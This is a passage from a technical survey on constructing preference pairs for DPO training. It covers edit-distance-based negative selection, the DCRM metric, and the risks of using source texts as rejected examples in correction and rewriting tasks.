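The procedure picks the sentence with "agrees" as the rejected text. Without step 3, "agreed the plan" would tie for closest, and the corrector might learn to avoid it even though it is normal British usage. In a rewriting task, the unedited source is often among the nearest candidates.

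A stricter step 3 makes the labels more reliable but leaves less data. In *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences* (2026), raising the minimum score gap from 1 to 5 cut the number of pairs from 148,764 to 1,815. The share of chosen texts written by a stronger teacher model also rose, from about 30% at the two lowest settings to between 35% and 38% at the three highest, and the answers became shorter on average. A developer should therefore check for unintended contrasts after filtering as well as before.

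The scoring rule matters as much as the threshold. *Better Policies, Worse Verifier Audits* (2026) compares two rules on the same pool of candidates, with the same model, training recipe and number of pairs (4,000). One rule ranked candidates with a hard gate, and the other added up their scores. After DPO, the model trained on the hard gate's pairs hit the target in 31.1% of its samples, and the other model did so in 13.4%. A rule that finds good chosen texts doesn't necessarily find good rejected ones. A third rule was the best on validation data at picking a single top answer, but its pairs trained a much weaker model than the hard gate's pairs did.

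### An application to search optimization

In *Beyond the Vacuum*, Sourirajan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used this procedure to train a model that advises website owners. The model reads a query and five documents, then recommends how to rewrite one of them so that an AI search engine cites it more. It can combine any of 15 strategies, such as adding statistics or shortening the text, which gives 32,768 combinations.

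Each candidate is a list of 15 yes-or-no choices, so the researchers used Hamming distance, the number of positions at which two lists differ. For each training example, a search program tried up to 50 combinations of these choices. The search engine answered the query five times for each combination, and the researchers recorded the rewritten document's average visibility and its standard error. They chose the combination with the highest average, provided it was significantly more visible than the unedited document. The rejected combination was the one closest to the chosen combination that had significantly lower visibility. If several were equally close, they took the one with the smallest significant difference in visibility.

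The significance test lets through too many pairs, because the chosen combination is the one with the highest of up to 50 noisy averages. If 50 combinations were equally good, the highest average would typically be about 2.2 standard errors too high, and roughly a third of the others would wrongly pass as significantly worse. Picking the closest of these as the negative makes the problem worse, because combinations that differ in one strategy are the most likely to be equally good. Measuring both combinations again before accepting the pair would remove most of this bias.

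The researchers first trained the model to imitate the chosen outputs, then applied DPO. The scores below measure how much of the search engine's answer cites the document, with more weight on earlier sentences. An unedited document scored 20.03.

| Training outputs | Imitation only | With DPO added |
|---|---|---|
| List of strategies | 24.12 | 23.92 |
| Reasoning followed by the list | 29.27 | 32.62 |

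DPO did not help with the bare lists. Sourirajan and colleagues attribute this to the two lists in each pair being too short and too similar for the model to learn much from them. To add reasoning, they had a larger model write a justification for each list separately, based on the measured scores. For the rejected list, they showed the larger model only the scores of combinations that did no better, and did not tell it that a better one existed. The rejected reasoning was therefore sensible and probably similar in style to the chosen reasoning.

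Adding the reasoning also meant that the two texts were no longer close in wording, because the larger model had written each explanation from scratch. The successful pairs were therefore similar in the strategies they recommended but not close in edit distance. The researchers also didn't try a random or distant combination from among the significantly worse ones, so the experiment doesn't show whether choosing the closest helped.

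The model also learned only what the score measured. Its rewrites made documents more visible, but a language model rated them less faithful to the originals, at 4.90 compared with 8.29 for unedited documents.

### Words, characters and length

Counting in words or in characters can change which candidate is closest. Compare the chosen grammar sentence with three others:

| Text | Words | Characters |
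|---|---|---|
| "The committee agreed to the plan in Monday" | 1 | 1 |
| "The committee agreed to the plan on Sunday" | 1 | 2 |
| "The committee never agreed to the plan on Monday" | 1 | 6 |

At the word level, a wrong preposition, a wrong day and a reversal of the meaning are equally close. At the character level, the preposition is closest and the reversal is farthest. Character distance also makes spelling mistakes look very close, so a search for the nearest negative may return mostly typos. Typos are useful for training a spelling corrector, but a competent language model rarely makes them.

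Neither version handles reordering well. "On Monday the committee agreed to the plan" has the same words and meaning as the chosen sentence, but its word-level distance is 4, half the length of the sentence. Some measures used in translation, such as Translation Edit Rate, count moving a phrase as one edit. In *Edit Distances and Their Applications to Downstream Tasks*, do Carmo and Kanojia (2024) treat moving words as a basic edit, alongside inserting, deleting and replacing them. They also warn that edit distances are an imperfect record of the work people do when they correct machine translations.

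Raw distance tends to grow with length, so many researchers convert it to a similarity between 0 and 1:

```
similarity = 1 − distance / (length of the longer text)
```

*FLAWS* (2025), a benchmark for finding errors in scientific papers, uses this formula with words, and *VDE Bench* (2026), which tests the editing of text in images, uses it with characters. *Asymptotic Hausdorff and Language Similarity* (2026) describes a version that divides by the number of steps in the edit path, including steps that leave a word unchanged. For the reordered sentence, the path has two insertions, two deletions and six unchanged words, so the normalized distance is 4/10, compared with 4/8 when dividing by the length of the longer text.

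Normalizing can change which candidate is closest if the candidates have different lengths. Suppose the chosen text has 100 words. A 40-word candidate with no words in common and a 200-word candidate that contains the whole chosen text both have a distance of 100. Dividing each distance by the length of the longer text in the pair gives 1 for the short candidate and 0.5 for the long one.

Normalization also makes a fixed cut-off looser for long texts. With a 5% cut-off, a rejected answer can differ from an 800-word chosen answer by 40 words. *Excision Score* (2025) describes a related problem in evaluating revisions. As the unchanged part of a document grows, normalized edit similarity approaches 1 even if the edit is wrong, so the paper recommends comparing the changes instead of the whole texts.

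### DCRM

Instead of filtering by quality and then minimizing distance, Huang and Goyal combine both in one number, the distance-calibrated reward margin (DCRM):

```
DCRM = ( σ(r) − 0.5 ) / ( e + p + 1 )
```

Here r is the reward margin, e is the edit distance in tokens, and p is the absolute difference between the reference model's log-probabilities for the two texts. The numerator stands for the differences a developer wants to teach, and the denominator stands for all differences. Adding 1 avoids division by zero.

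The table applies the formula to three candidates for the rejected text.

| Candidate | r | e | p | Top | Bottom | DCRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8 | 4 | 2 | 0.190 | 7 | 0.027 |
| B | 2.0 | 60 | 20 | 0.381 | 81 | 0.005 |
| C | 0.05 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.012 | 2.5 | 0.005 |

B is the worst text and C is the closest, but A's DCRM is more than five times that of either. The four-step procedure would also choose A as the rejected text if it required a margin of at least 0.5, but it would choose B if it required a margin of 1.

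DCRM has no test of reliability, so it is sensitive to reward model errors when two texts are close. If the reward model overestimated C's margin as 0.3, C's DCRM would be 0.030 and C would be selected.

The margins in the datasets below were far smaller than in this example, with averages between 0.01 and 0.03. At that size, σ(r) − 0.5 is almost exactly r/4, so DCRM was in effect proportional to the margin divided by the distance. In some datasets, edit distance also made up most of the denominator.

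### Three types of dataset

Huang and Goyal used DCRM to compare three common ways of building pairs. In the first, both texts come from the same model, and a reward model chooses the better one. The second also uses a reward model, but the texts come from two different models. In the third, the texts again come from two models, but the stronger model's text is always the chosen one.

They used DPO to train Llama-2-7B-Chat, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct and Gemma-2B-IT on about 60,000 UltraFeedback prompts. The table shows the averages for Llama 2 and its length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval, which was 12.57% before training.

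| Source of the two texts | Who picks the chosen text | e | p | r | DCRM (× 100,000) | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 itself | Reward model | 427 | 32 | 0.028 | 4.54 | 22.36% |
| Gemma-2-9B | Reward model | 370 | 92 | 0.017 | 2.87 | 15.89% |
| Mistral-7B | Reward model | 526 | 159 | 0.021 | 1.59 | 15.49% |
| Gemma-2-9B and Mistral-7B | Reward model | 542 | 226 | 0.020 | 1.13 | 14.13% |
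| Gemma-2-9B and Mistral-7B | Always Gemma | 542 | 226 | 0.010 | 0.43 | 13.26% |

The five datasets rank in the same order by DCRM as by win rate, but not by edit distance. The paired Gemma answers were the closest in wording, yet training on them produced a much weaker model than training on Llama 2's own answers.

Always choosing Gemma's answer lowered Llama 2's raw win rate from 10.43% to 8.99%, although the length-adjusted rate rose slightly. The result for Llama 3.2 is unclear. The paper's main table gives a length-adjusted win rate of 10.31%, down from 14.15% before training, but its appendix gives 17.79% for the same dataset and lists 10.31% under a different one.

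Across a larger set of training runs, the gain in AlpacaEval win rate had a correlation of 0.59 with DCRM, −0.51 with edit distance, −0.55 with the gap in log-probability and 0.43 with the reward margin. DCRM was the best predictor, but not by much. Even if all three models were trained on each of the 13 kinds of dataset, the 95% confidence interval for the 0.59 correlation would run from about 0.34 to 0.76. Gains levelled off at high DCRM values. DCRM's correlation with gains was 0.49 on Arena-Hard and only 0.20 on MT-Bench, which tests multi-turn conversations.

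These correlations don't show that closeness caused the gains, because the datasets also differed in who wrote the texts, and a model's own answers tend to be closer to each other than to another model's answers. A better test is to select different pairs from the same set of answers.

### What the models picked up

The idea behind DCRM is that training works better when more of the differences between the two texts in a pair are desired ones. To check this, Huang and Goyal had GPT-4o-mini name the three most prominent differences in each of 200 pairs. The options included 11 relevant features, such as correctness and helpfulness, and 21 irrelevant ones, such as humor and tone. They then compared each model's answers before and after training in the same way.

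The models picked up differences roughly in proportion to how common they were in the data. In the run on Llama 2's own answers, the match was somewhat closer for irrelevant features than for relevant ones. The Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two distributions, which is zero when they are identical, was 0.13 for irrelevant features and 0.21 for relevant ones.

A difference counted as desired if it concerned a relevant feature and the chosen text was better. Desired differences made up 41.8% of the differences in pairs of Llama 2's own answers and 36.3% in pairs that always preferred Gemma. After training on these pairs, desired changes made up 29.8% and 18.8% of the changes in the model's answers, respectively. The other three datasets all produced between 28.7% and 29.5%, so the measure is too coarse to explain the smaller performance gaps.

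The problem with always using Gemma's answer as the chosen one was that Gemma used more emojis and formatting symbols than Mistral, and Llama 2 learned to do the same. Five of the ten tokens whose frequency increased most were parts of emojis.

Something similar happened in mathematics when the researchers used human solutions as the preferred text and Llama 2's own solutions as the rejected text. The human solutions contained more digits than Llama 2's, and after training the model wrote more digits too, often in repetitive and meaningless calculations. Its accuracy on GSM8K fell from 23.9% to 18.2%.

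### Selecting pairs by DCRM

To test DCRM as a selection rule, the researchers collected five answers per prompt from each source and trained on the pair with the highest DCRM. They compared this with training on the pair with the largest reward margin, and with using versions of DCRM that left out either edit distance or the log-probability gap. The table shows length-adjusted AlpacaEval win rates.

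| Trained model | Source of the answers | Margin only | Margin and edit distance | Margin and log-probability gap | Full DCRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | Itself | 22.36 | 22.10 | 24.04 | 22.41 |
| Llama 2 7B | Mistral-7B | 15.49 | 16.86 | 17.13 | 17.42 |
| Llama 2 7B | Gemma-2-9B and Mistral-7B | 16.20 | 16.80 | 17.54 | 16.82 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | Itself | 22.80 | 24.58 | 24.19 | 24.77 |
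| Llama 3.2 1B | Mistral-7B | 19.43 | 21.08 | 21.00 | 21.73 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | Gemma-2-9B and Mistral-7B | 21.72 | 23.43 | 23.16 | 24.53 |
| Gemma 2B | Itself | 27.03 | 26.73 | 28.20 | 28.08 |
| Gemma 2B | Mistral-7B | 22.96 | 25.37 | 25.89 | 26.71 |
| Gemma 2B | Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B | 24.41 | 25.89 | 24.12 | 26.14 |

Full DCRM beat the largest margin in all nine rows, by an average of 1.8 points. Edit distance and margin together beat margin alone in seven rows and averaged 1.2 points higher across all nine. AlpacaEval has 805 prompts, so each win rate has a standard error of up to about 1.5 points, and the consistent direction matters more than any single difference. These results are reasonable evidence that closeness helps when the developer also considers quality.

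Selecting by edit distance did no better than selecting by the gap in log-probability, which gained 1.4 points on average. Adding edit distance to a rule that already used the other two quantities gained only 0.4 points and lowered the win rate in three rows. The largest drop was for Llama 2's own answers, although the Arena-Hard win rate in that row rose from 14.6% to 16.1%.

A further test on Llama 2's own answers removed the reward margin, so that closeness alone decided which pair to use.

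| Selection rule | Win rate |
|---|---|
| No preference training | 12.57% |
| Smallest edit distance | 13.97% |
| Smallest log-probability gap | 15.89% |
| Smallest sum of the two | 14.81% |
| Largest reward margin | 22.36% |
| Highest DCRM | 22.41% |

Choosing the pair with the most similar wording lost most of the benefit of preference training. When the margin was already in use, adding both measures of distance changed the win rate by only 0.05 points. Huang and Goyal explain that the closest pairs lack the desired differences as well as the irrelevant ones. If two of five answers are nearly the same, they are usually about equally good.

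DCRM did help Llama 2 keep its accuracy on math problems. Training on the largest-margin pairs lowered its GSM8K accuracy from 23.3% to 21.5%, but training on the highest-DCRM pairs left it almost unchanged at 23.4%.

None of these results concern near-identical texts. Selecting by DCRM reduced the average edit distance between Llama 2's own answers only from 427 tokens to 370, and even the dataset with the most similar pairs, built from Gemma 2B's short answers, averaged 197. The experiments support avoiding needless differences between long answers, but they don't show what happens when the rejected text differs from the chosen one by a single word.

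### Where wording and meaning diverge

Two texts can be close in wording but far apart in meaning, or the reverse. *MindCopilot* (2026), a paper on writing with AI help, gives the example of a temperature that changes from 273 K to 298 K. The edit distance is only two characters, but water freezes at 273 K, while 298 K is the temperature of a warm room.

This flaw is serious when edit distance is used to measure editing effort, but less serious when it is used to choose negatives. A rejected text with one wrong number is a good near negative, as long as its score reflects the error.

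Edit distance can also favor a different error from the one a developer wants to correct. The two wrong programs from Cai and colleagues, described earlier, illustrate this. Changing the correct `max(xs)` to `min(xs)`, which returns the smallest number, takes two character edits. Changing it to `max(0, max(xs))`, which fails only when every number is negative, takes eight. Edit distance therefore favors `min(xs)`, even though it behaves much less like the correct program. A developer who wants to teach the model about negative numbers would have to use `max(0, max(xs))` as the rejected text instead.

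In *PREDICT*, Aroca-Ouellette, Mackraz and colleagues (2024) show that edit distance can also miss the form of a text. They asked GPT-4o to summarize an encyclopedia article about hot dogs, twice as a haiku and once as a short sentence. The first haiku begins "A sausage in bun", the second begins "Grilled or steamed sausage", and the sentence lists toppings such as mustard and relish.

| Pair | Edit distance | Normalized edit distance |
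|---|---|---|
| The two haiku | 17 | 0.85 |
| First haiku and sentence | 16 | 0.76 |
| Second haiku and sentence | 17 | 0.81 |

Each haiku is closer in normalized distance to the sentence than to the other haiku. A language model that judged whether each text was a haiku gave both haiku the highest possible score and the sentence the lowest. If a developer used the first haiku as the chosen text to teach a model to write better haiku, edit distance would select the prose sentence as the closest negative. The pair would then teach the difference between verse and prose rather than what makes a haiku better.

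The researchers also tested edit distance more systematically, using GPT-4o to play users with particular style preferences. Each writing agent knew some subset of one user's preferences. If edit distance captured style, agents that knew more should have written texts closer to the user's. The correlation between edit distance and how well the agent knew the preferences was −0.44 when the user edited the agent's draft, but only −0.17 when the user wrote a text independently. Dividing the distance by length strengthened these correlations slightly, to −0.48 and −0.22. Scores from a language-model judge that checked each text against the true preferences correlated more strongly with the agent's knowledge, at 0.58 and 0.56.

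Edit distance seems more informative when one text is an edited version of the other. Texts written separately, including independently sampled candidates, differ in many arbitrary ways that can hide the difference that matters.

*SP^2DPO* (2026) uses a language model to directly judge the difference between the two texts in a pair. The model names the main kind of difference, such as factuality, reasoning or style, then rates the size of the difference and its confidence that the chosen text is better. It is told to give low ratings when the difference is minor or mostly stylistic, so that training enforces those preferences only weakly. Unlike edit distance, these ratings can distinguish a wrong temperature from a harmless rewording, but they require a model call for every pair and may reflect the model's biases.

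### Edit distance and likelihood displacement

A developer might also use edit distance to find pairs likely to cause displacement. Pal and colleagues (2024) suggested that DPO makes the chosen text less likely when the edit distance is small relative to length. Razin and colleagues tested edit distance against CHES, their similarity score based on hidden states.

The researchers repeated the earlier experiment with groups of 512 pairs, this time ranking the pairs by normalized edit distance and by a third measure, the dot product of the two texts' final hidden states. Ranking by CHES put the groups in exactly the right order for every model. With the other two measures, the chosen texts became more likely in almost every group, and the few decreases were small. Results were similar on another dataset, AlpacaFarm, and with another loss, IPO.

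Part of the explanation may be that CHES depends on length, as noted earlier. If every hidden state were the same vector h, and the chosen and rejected texts had n⁺ and n⁻ tokens, the score would be

```
CHES = n⁺ · (n⁻ − n⁺) · (h·h)
```

This is positive whenever the rejected text is longer. Real hidden states vary, but more than 99% of the dot products between them were positive for Llama-3-8B on UltraFeedback, so length has a similar effect. One of the highest-scoring pairs has a 268-token chosen text about braiding hair and a 564-token rejected one. One of the lowest-scoring pairs has a 508-token chosen recipe for crab bisque and a 16-token rejected text that contains no recipe.

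Edit distance can't detect this pattern, because it stays the same when the chosen and rejected texts are swapped. The difference in length alone might therefore have predicted displacement fairly well, but Razin and colleagues did not include it in the comparison. Length isn't the whole explanation, since their filter for unsafe requests used a length-corrected version of CHES and still raised the refusal rate.

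Edit distance may also be less informative for ordinary preference pairs. Two long answers written separately rarely share long passages, so their normalized distances are probably all high, and small differences between them may mean little. By contrast, the pairs in the tweet experiment by Yuan and colleagues, described earlier, were near-identical, and displacement increased with the length of the shared ending. The raw word-level distance was 1 in every case, so it could not have predicted this increase. The normalized distance fell from 1 to 1/2 to 1/6, in the same order as the chosen text's probability.

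## What a model learns when the source text is the negative

A system that corrects, simplifies or restyles text turns a source text into a changed version. Its developer can therefore build a preference pair with the source as the rejected text and any good rewrite as the chosen text. The source is already available, is always on topic and usually shares most of its words with the rewrite. If it has a known fault, the developer also doesn't need a judge to decide which text is better. Developers also reject the source specifically to stop the model from copying its input.

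### How well copying scores

Fine-tuning on good rewrites does little to stop a model from copying its source, because most of a good rewrite is a copy. Suppose the source is "The committee have agree to the plan on Monday" and the rewrite is "The committee agreed to the plan on Monday". Seven of the rewrite's eight words come from the source, and fine-tuning rewards the model for all seven. If the source is used as the rejected text in DPO, the shared opening, "The committee", cancels in the loss, and the first difference the model learns from is "agreed" against "have".

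Common scores are lenient towards copying too. SARI, for example, compares an output with both the source and the reference revision, and gives credit for words rightly kept as well as for words rightly added or deleted. *Reviser* (Diab, 2026) trained two kinds of editing model with ordinary supervised training, at only 100 or 300 million parameters. One kind rewrites the whole text, and the other moves a cursor through the source, inserting and deleting tokens. CoEdIT and IteraTeR are collections of texts with human-approved revisions.

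| System | SARI, CoEdIT | SARI, IteraTeR | Correct text left unchanged, CoEdIT / IteraTeR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy of the input | 57.9 | 66.7 | 100% / 100% |
| Rewriter, 100M | 50.4 | 47.1 | 41% / 30% |
| Cursor editor, 100M | 57.6 | 46.1 | 31% / 5% |
| Rewriter, 300M | 54.8 | 49.7 | 48% / 26% |
| Cursor editor, 300M | 59.3 | 46.2 | 33% / 4% |

Of Diab's four models, only the larger cursor editor beat copying the source unchanged on CoEdIT, and none beat it on IteraTeR, even though copying corrects nothing. A 770-million-parameter editor trained on CoEdIT's own data did better than all four on both, but it scored below copying on IteraTeR (58.6).

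For the last column, Diab gave each model the reference revision as input and counted how often the model left it unchanged. The figures somewhat overstate needless editing, since some CoEdIT instructions ask for a paraphrase, and a second paraphrase is a fair response. Even so, a model can evidently both copy too much and edit too much. The cursor editor left most texts nearly unchanged when asked for a paraphrase, but it changed about two-thirds of the CoEdIT references.

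### A rule that rejects copies

In *MACRO*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) used copies of the source as negatives in a rewriting task. A language model first classifies a sentence, for instance as being about sports. It then has to change the sentence as little as possible so that it classifies the new version under a given target label, such as health. The edit is meant to show which words the original classification depended on.

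For each sentence, the model writes ten candidates, and each candidate gets three scores:

```
flip   = 1 if the model now predicts the target label, otherwise 0
margin = σ( target label's score − original label's score )     if flip = 1
         σ( fall in the original label's score )                if flip = 0
edit   = 1 − distance(source, candidate) / length(source)
```

The distance is the Levenshtein distance from the source to the candidate, whereas the selection procedure described earlier uses the distance between the chosen and rejected texts. The total is a weighted sum, with a weight of 1 for flip and edit and between 0.5 and 2 for margin. The candidate with the highest total becomes the chosen text and the one with the lowest becomes the rejected text, but if any candidate is an exact copy of the source, the copy becomes the rejected text.

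If the rejected text were chosen by score alone, it would rarely be a copy of the source. With all weights at 1, a copy gets 0 for flip, 0.5 for margin and 1 for edit, a total of 1.5. A candidate that changes half the sentence without affecting the prediction gets 1.0. The exception that makes the copy the rejected text therefore often displaces a failed, heavily edited candidate, which would have taught the model not to change too much.

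Wang and colleagues trained four models with 4 to 12 billion parameters in seven languages, on news-like sentences and Bible verses. The table averages their results over the models and both datasets. Similarity measures how close the rewrite is in meaning to the source, with a maximum of 1.

| Method | Prediction changed | Similarity to source | Exact copies, compared with prompting |
|---|---|---|---|
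| Prompting only | 62.5% | 0.65 | – |
| Fine-tuning on the chosen texts | 67.6% | 0.64 | 20% fewer |
| DPO (MACRO) | 68.9% | 0.67 | 58% fewer |

DPO's advantage over fine-tuning was small in the first two columns, and on the news-like sentences fine-tuning changed the prediction slightly more often. The large difference was in copying. Both methods used the same chosen texts, so the rejected texts probably account for that difference. Wang and colleagues credit the rule about copies, but they never trained a model without it, so the other rejected texts may have contributed. Copying did not disappear, and in one published example the trained model returns a Swahili sentence word for word.

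The researchers removed each of the three scores in turn. For an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model on English news-like sentences, removing the flip score lowered the share of changed predictions from 74% to 53% and brought the rewrites closer to the source. The rule forbids only exact copies, so a candidate with one pointless change could still become the chosen text. Removing the edit score raised the share of changed predictions to 93%, but the average distance from the source rose from 31% to 67% of its length, and similarity fell from 0.66 to 0.35. Penalizing copies therefore seems safe only if something else penalizes large edits.

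### Drafts that a person has corrected

Many companies already have machine drafts that people have improved. The draft can serve as the rejected text, much as in CLAIR, where a stronger model made the improvements. In *Post-edits Are Preferences Too*, Berger, Exel and colleagues (2024) did this with machine translations corrected by professional editors. They argue that such labels are more reliable than a judge's choice between two finished translations, because the editor writes the second text to improve on the first.

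Their data had 7,000 translations from English into German and 9,290 into Russian, all produced by systems other than Tower-Base, the model being trained. They used IPO, a method related to DPO that aims for a fixed gap between the chosen and rejected texts instead of an ever wider one. They also tried IPO with a likelihood term on the chosen text, and tried both versions after first fine-tuning the model on the corrections. The scores below come from XCOMET-XXL, a learned measure of translation quality.

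| Training | German | Russian |
|---|---|---|
| None | 94.75 | 65.07 |
| Fine-tuning on corrections | 97.01 | 93.55 |
| IPO | 97.18 | 72.90 |
| IPO with a likelihood term | 97.51 | 93.73 |
| Fine-tuning, then IPO | 97.48 | 94.40 |
| Fine-tuning, then IPO with a likelihood term | 97.57 | 94.76 |

Before training, the model could hardly translate into Russian and often translated its instructions instead. IPO alone didn't fix this, since it teaches only the difference between two translations. Once the model had learned the task from fine-tuning, using the drafts as the rejected text added 0.5 to 1.2 points.

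Fine-tuning also makes the uncorrected drafts more likely. For Russian, it raised the probability of the drafts more than that of the corrections. IPO on its own had the opposite problem and lowered the probability of both texts, another case of likelihood displacement. Berger and colleagues also point out that IPO aims for the same gap between the two texts in every pair. If two translations share a long opening, the whole gap has to come from the few remaining words.

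Editors had left 6.4% of the German translations and 56.7% of the Russian ones unchanged. In these pairs the chosen and rejected texts are identical, so they cancel and the model learns nothing from them under IPO. Only fine-tuning or a likelihood term can use the fact that the draft was already good. Losing that signal does little harm here, because the model receives the English sentence and not the draft, so it can't copy or overedit the draft. For a model that does receive the draft, the unchanged texts would be the best evidence of when not to edit.

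### Learning from users' edits

Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues (2026), in *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits*, studied the same kind of pair for writing assistants. When a user edits the assistant's draft, the edited version becomes the chosen text and the draft becomes the rejected one. Their theory assumes that users change a worse text into a better one more often than the reverse, in proportion to how much better it is. Under this assumption, the labels follow the Bradley–Terry model, even though one text is an edit of the other.

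A user may correct only some of a draft's faults. Fine-tuning on the edited text teaches the model to reproduce the faults that remain. In DPO, those faults appear in both the edited text and the rejected draft, so their effects largely cancel. The researchers tested this with language models that simulated users with hidden style preferences. "Thorough" users edited for all their preferences, and "partial" users edited for a random few. The researchers trained the assistant, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, on 10,000 or 20,000 edits and then had it write for thorough users. The table shows how much those users still had to edit, measured as token edits divided by draft length, so lower is better.

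| Training | Summaries: thorough / partial | Emails: thorough / partial |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.95 / 0.94 | 0.51 / 0.49 |
| Fine-tuning on edited texts | 0.54 / 0.93 | 0.42 / 0.45 |
| DPO | 1.08 / 0.83 | 0.34 / 0.34 |
| DPO with a likelihood term | 0.21 / 0.36 | 0.34 / 0.49 |

As the theory predicts, DPO did better than fine-tuning when the training edits were partial. But when the edits to summaries were thorough, DPO made the assistant worse than it was without training. DPO-trained models tended to repeat themselves until they reached the length limit, and the researchers had to cut off the repetitions before scoring. The likelihood term helped greatly with summaries but not with emails, so these results do not support using one loss for every kind of edit.

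Users may also add information that was not available to the model. Jeong, Byun and colleagues (2026), in *Actionable Feedback*, examined 30,000 notes that an AI system drafted from medical consultations and that clinicians then edited. They estimate that more than 45% of the edited notes contain at least one change with no support in the model's input, such as the addition of a recent laboratory result.

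Because the real notes are private, the researchers simulated similar edits to hospital summaries and fine-tuned three models on them. The models' summaries then covered more of what clinicians had written but were less faithful to the patient records. Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct's score on a five-point accuracy scale fell from 3.39 to 1.94. When the researchers had GPT-5.5 find and undo the unsupported edits before training, this largely prevented the loss of faithfulness.

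Jeong and colleagues did not use preference pairs, but the problem could be worse with them. If the edited note includes a laboratory result that the draft lacks, that result is one of the differences between the two texts, so DPO trains the model to add it. Undoing that edit makes the texts the same at that point, so the model no longer learns to add the result but still learns from the other corrections.

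### The risk of needless edits

When the prompt contains the source text and the rejected text is always a copy of it, a model can predict every label from whether the text differs from the source. This is an extreme case of mean bias, through which a model learns to give weight to a consistent difference between chosen and rejected texts.

In the log-linear model, suppose each chosen text is one unit better than the source and has a second feature, "changed", that the source lacks. Training adds equal weight to quality and "changed", as it did to quality and style in the earlier worked example. Given a correct sentence, the trained model favours a harmless but pointless edit over no edit, and training does not discourage an edit that makes the sentence one unit worse.

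A real model may not behave this way, because it can also learn to recognize errors. The risk is an inference, and the experiments above could not have revealed it because every sentence in MACRO needs a change and Berger and Misra's models don't receive the draft as input.

The closest evidence comes from style transfer. In *Style Transfer with Multi-iteration Preference Optimization*, Liu and May (2024) scored rewrites on style, fluency and similarity in meaning to the source, then chose the rewrite with the highest combined score and rejected the one with the lowest. In preliminary experiments, the chosen rewrite sometimes scored worse than the rejected one on one of the three measures. When this happened in many pairs, the trained model got worse on that measure. Liu and May reduced the problem by adjusting how much each measure counted, based on how many pairs had a chosen rewrite that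 scored worse on it. A source text is perfectly similar to itself, so if it were the rejected text, the chosen text would score worse on similarity in nearly every pair.

Grammar correctors are especially exposed because language models already tend to overcorrect, which means changing text that has no error. *Adapting LLMs for Minimal-edit Grammatical Error Correction* (2025) traces this to their training, which favours fluent text over minimal changes. Standard tests penalize it because they count a wrong correction as worse than a missed error. They use the F0.5 score, which gives precision (the share of edits that are right) more weight than recall (the share of errors corrected):

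```
F0.5 = 1.25 · precision · recall / ( 0.25 · precision + recall )
```

A corrector with a precision of 0.6 and a recall of 0.4 scores 0.55. If training against copies swapped these two numbers, the score would fall to 0.43.

Most recent work tries to limit overcorrection. *Larger Context Window, Fewer Overcorrections* (2026) does so through the wording of instructions and by giving the model several sentences at once. *Leveraging What's Overfixed* (2025) instead provokes overcorrection to catch more errors, then removes the bad edits in a separate step. Overall performance fell when general-purpose models such as GPT-4o-mini did the second step, so needless edits may be hard to repair.

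### When edit distance selects the source

A developer can end up rejecting the source without deciding to. Suppose a corrector produces these three faulty candidates for the committee sentence, and the chosen text is again "The committee agreed to the plan on Monday".

| Candidate | Word-level distance from the chosen text |
|---|---|
| Unchanged source: "The committee have agree to the plan on Monday" | 2 |
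| "The committee has agreed on the plan for Monday" | 3 |
| "On Monday everyone was happy with the decision" | 8 |

All three are clearly worse than the chosen text, so the selection procedure picks the nearest one, the source, as the rejected text. It would pick a different one only if the corrector had also produced a closer mistake, such as the sentence with "agrees", which is at a distance of 1.

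Small corrections make this more likely. If the source has one wrong word, it is one edit from the chosen text, and no other faulty candidate can be closer. If it has several errors, a candidate that fixes some of them is closer than the source. So the procedure will tend to reject the source where the model most needs to learn restraint. How often this happens depends on which candidates the model samples, and none of these studies has measured it.

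Including source sentences without errors would help reduce overcorrection, provided the judge rates them as correct. The unchanged source would then be among the best candidates and could become the chosen text. But a judge biased toward polished prose may rank a needless rewrite higher, and training on that pair would directly reinforce overcorrection.

### Remedies

A developer can vary the rejected text so that the amount of change from the source no longer predicts the label. In the first three rows of the table, the source is the faulty committee sentence and the chosen text is "The committee agreed to the plan on Monday." In the last row, that correct sentence is the source.

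| Rejected text | Edits from source: chosen / rejected | Lesson |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged source | 2 / 0 | Correct the error |
| "The committee agrees to the plan on Monday" | 2 / 2 | Choose the right correction |
| "The committee approved the proposal at Monday's meeting" | 2 / 7 | Change only what is wrong |
| The same overedited sentence, with a correct source | 0 / 6 | Leave correct text alone |

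The pair with "agrees" is useful because both texts are equally far from the source, so it neither rewards nor penalizes change as such.

Pairs in which the unchanged source is the chosen text address the risk most directly. In the log-linear example, let a share p of the pairs choose an unchanged source over an edit that makes it one unit worse. With long training, the weight on "changed" settles at

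```
weight = log( (1 − p) / p ) / (2β)
```

This is about 1.1/β if a tenth of the pairs are of this kind, 0.4/β if three-tenths are, and zero if half are. The weight on quality keeps growing, so even a small share of these pairs eventually stops the model from preferring harmful edits. But the model still prefers harmless, pointless edits until these pairs make up half the total.

There is little experimental evidence for this remedy. Diab's training data included examples that needed no change, yet the models still altered most of the correct texts. Those models were small and did not use preference pairs, and Diab did not train a version without these examples. A developer who has only users' edits must find a rejected text for each draft the user accepted. Otherwise, the pair contributes nothing to DPO training.

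The case for overedited negatives is somewhat better, because MACRO's rewrites grew much larger without the edit score. However, that score affected both the chosen and the rejected texts, so the experiment doesn't show the effect of overedited negatives alone. *Edit-level Majority Voting Mitigates Over-Correction in LLM-based Grammatical Error Correction* (Goto, Sakai and Watanabe, 2026) describes a method that could help to find them. It samples several corrections from one model and takes a majority vote on each edit, without further training. A developer could use a sample with several outvoted edits as the rejected text, after checking that those edits are unnecessary. Goto and colleagues use the vote only to produce the final correction, so this use is untested.

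No study here compares a mix of negatives with the source text alone. The drug-interaction experiment by Riyazat and colleagues indirectly supports using a mix, since removing one kind of edited negative mainly hurt the ability it targeted. A corrector may likewise need separate negatives for missed errors, wrong corrections and needless changes.

### What to measure

A developer should measure how often the model edits text that needs no change and how often it copies text that does need one, both before and after preference training. If using the source as the rejected text has harmed the model, the first rate will rise and the second will fall. An average score can hide this, as the SARI results for copying suggest.

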